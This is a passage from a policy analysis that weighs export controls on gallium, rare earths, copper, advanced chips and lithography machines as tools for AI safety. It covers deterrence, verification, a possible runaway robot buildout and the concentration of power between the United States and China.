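In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory of "weaponized interdependence", in which governments use shared economic networks to coerce each other. They argued that many networks grow around a few hubs, which gives some governments far more power than others, whereas earlier theories held that mutual dependence through trade restrains every country. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut off its rivals (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

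China's refineries give it the power to refuse shipments and to learn from licence applications who uses each material and for what. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American dependence on Chinese rare earths, argues that Beijing used its licensing in 2025 to map its rivals' defence industries.

The United States has similar power over advanced chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones in Taiwan, but it relies on American technology, so American law can restrict whom it supplies.

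When each country can hurt the other, both have a reason to hold back. Suppose a government values the benefit of a cutoff at $10 billion and expects retaliation to cost it $50 billion. It should refrain if it puts the chance of retaliation above 20%. The threat of retaliation deters large steps better than small ones, because a small step is less likely to provoke a costly response. American officials prepared for a Chinese reaction to the November 2026 chip rule but issued it anyway, and the truce survived.

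Deterrence also weakens as countries find other suppliers. China's threat to withhold magnets will deter less once more American magnet plants open, and American threats will deter less as Chinese chipmakers improve. A government that expects its leverage to shrink has a reason to use it early.

### Six tests for a safety control

A mineral control can work well in a trade dispute and still be useless for AI safety. Cutting off supply only has to harm the other side to be useful in bargaining, whereas a safety control has to limit AI specifically and take effect soon enough to matter.

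The table compares three minerals with advanced chips and with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced of these machines. The ratings are judgements based on the cases in this and earlier sections.

| Test | Gallium | Heavy rare earths | Copper | Advanced chips | Lithography machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the control? | China | China | Nobody | United States and Taiwan | Netherlands and United States |
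| How soon does it take effect? | Months, if complete | One to two months | Slowly | Days | A year or more |
| Can it hit AI without hitting cars and hospitals? | No | No | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Can inspectors detect diversion? | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Nearly always |
| Does using it destroy it? | Over about five years | Over five to ten years | Not applicable | Gradually | Very gradually |
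| Does it touch installed hardware? | No | Only through spare parts | No | Partly, through rental rules | No |

Chip controls act fastest. The November rule took effect three days after publication. By then, Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers they would stop some shipments until Washington granted licences, according to the Korean news report *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). China's magnet licensing took four to eight weeks to close car plants. Its gallium controls have not visibly stopped a chip factory in more than three years, though China has never cut off every buyer. A ban on lithography machines works slowly because chipmakers can keep using the machines they already have.

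The greatest weakness of mineral controls as a tool for governing AI is that they are hard to target at AI alone. By the IEA's estimates, data centres could account for just over a tenth of the world's gallium demand in 2030 and about 2% of its copper demand, and they can pay far more than most other users. If data centres outbid everyone else, a cut in the overall supply would have to remove nearly 90% of the gallium, or about 98% of the copper, before they ran short. Makers of phones, cars and power cables would run out long before that. Hospitals could suffer too, because MRI contrast agents contain gadolinium, which is on the same Chinese licensing list as dysprosium.

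Licences can be more selective than a general cut, because officials can approve a hospital's order and refuse a data centre's. China designed its suspended October rules to work this way. But gallium passes through wafer makers, chip factories and power converter makers before it reaches a server, so an official who licenses the metal often cannot know whether it will end up in an AI data centre or a phone charger.

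Chip rules have a milder version of this problem. Chinese firms could avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip was not for AI. The November rule limited this option, so some phone chips now need licences. An industry source cited by 박 expected Washington to approve most of these licences but thought the delays could seriously disrupt phone production.

Smugglers can melt gallium, mix it with metal from elsewhere and relabel it. The American dealer who was getting 200 kilograms a month out of China could have supplied enough gallium for a one-gigawatt data centre in 16 months. The same data centre would need about a million processors, which have serial numbers and draw enough power to be hard to hide. Smugglers move chips too, as the 7% forecast for China shows, but chips are much easier for inspectors to track than gallium. Lithography machines are easier still, because few companies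 buy them and they need regular service from the manufacturer.

All of these controls weaken with use because buyers look for alternatives. Planned gallium plants outside China could produce almost 400 tonnes a year by 2030. For minerals in general, *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* forecasts that most American and allied projects will reach full scale only around 2035. Chip limits have the same weakness. In *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, Van de Graaf (2025) suggests that they may have pushed Chinese companies to innovate, and cites DeepSeek, which trained a competitive model at a fraction of its American rivals' cost. Lithography controls would probably stay effective longest because ASML and its suppliers spent decades developing the machines.

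Mineral controls cannot switch off processors that are already running. If operators normally replace processors every five years, a complete halt to new ones would shrink the stock by about a fifth a year, or less if operators kept old ones running longer. Rules on who may rent computing power can restrict the use of installed processors, and the November rule is partly meant to do that.

### Raw materials in AI agreements

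No one appears to have published a proposal to use raw materials to limit AI under an international agreement, or to verify that countries are complying with one. Verification proposals mostly involve counting chips, inspecting data centres and monitoring what the chips compute.

Nuclear agreements offer a precedent for tracking a material. International inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, because a bomb needs one of them and few industries do. Gallium is less suited to this kind of accounting, because data centres need so little of it that an error of 1% of world output could hide enough for nearly three gigawatts of data centre capacity. Inspectors would also have little data to start from. Van de Graaf notes that the industry publishes hardly anything about its use of minerals.

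Tracking magnets might work better for robots. Building 100 million humanoids a year would take more neodymium and praseodymium than the world supplied in 2024, and a robot maker could not hide purchases on that scale from its suppliers. However, most refiners of these metals are in China, so other governments would have to trust the refiners' records.

The United States and China could discuss such ideas through the AI safety channel they agreed to set up in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). No public account links the channel to minerals.

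### Could minerals restrain a runaway buildout?

Mineral controls could slow the growth of robotics more than the growth of data centres. If robots began to build more robots and factories, they would need more magnets for their motors every year, and a government that controlled the refineries could limit the supply. A limit on motors would still work if a limit on software had failed, because a company can copy a program instantly but has to build each robot. Even a two-year delay could give governments time to write rules before the industry began to double every year.

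The limit would not last long. Robot makers could use ferrite magnets in many joints, and other countries could build refineries, perhaps in less than a year if robots did the work. The limit would also require China to restrict its own factories, and no other country could force it to do so. If China withheld metal only from foreign buyers, that would affect where robots were built more than how many were built.

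China's conduct so far looks like ordinary bargaining with no safety aim. It restricted gallium after American chip limits and rare earths after American tariffs, citing national security. In return it wanted easier access to American chips, which would speed up AI in China. The October clause on AI came closest to governing the technology, but it concerned military uses, not the risk of losing control of AI.

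This history would make a safety motive hard to believe. A government that withheld magnets to slow a dangerous buildout would also weaken a rival, and the rival would probably respond as it would to any trade attack. Mineral threats can also work against safety. If Washington wanted to limit chip sales because it thought AI was advancing too fast, China could respond by delaying magnets, as it did over tariffs.

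### Refining and the concentration of power

Some researchers worry that physical production could give one country lasting dominance. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI but still achieve industrial dominance. They also consider whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

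Control of refining could decide which country takes the lead in robot production. Suppose China kept its magnets for its own factories while its rivals spent three years building refineries. If Chinese robot production doubled every year, it would be eight times as large by the time the rivals had enough magnets to begin. Even if the rivals then grew just as fast, they would not catch up. China would not need to announce a ban, because slow export licensing would have much the same effect.

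But robots also need chips, and China depends on others for the best ones. A country with plenty of motors but too few processors could not replace its workers quickly. The strength of this protection depends on how much computing a robot needs to do a person's job, which is very uncertain. The United States could create the opposite concentration by keeping the best chips, and the AI that runs on them, for itself and its allies.

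If both governments used their controls fully, a short cutoff would probably favour China, because magnet shortages close factories within weeks while Chinese data centres could keep running the chips they have. A cutoff of five years or more might favour the United States, because building rare earth refineries is easier than matching TSMC and ASML.
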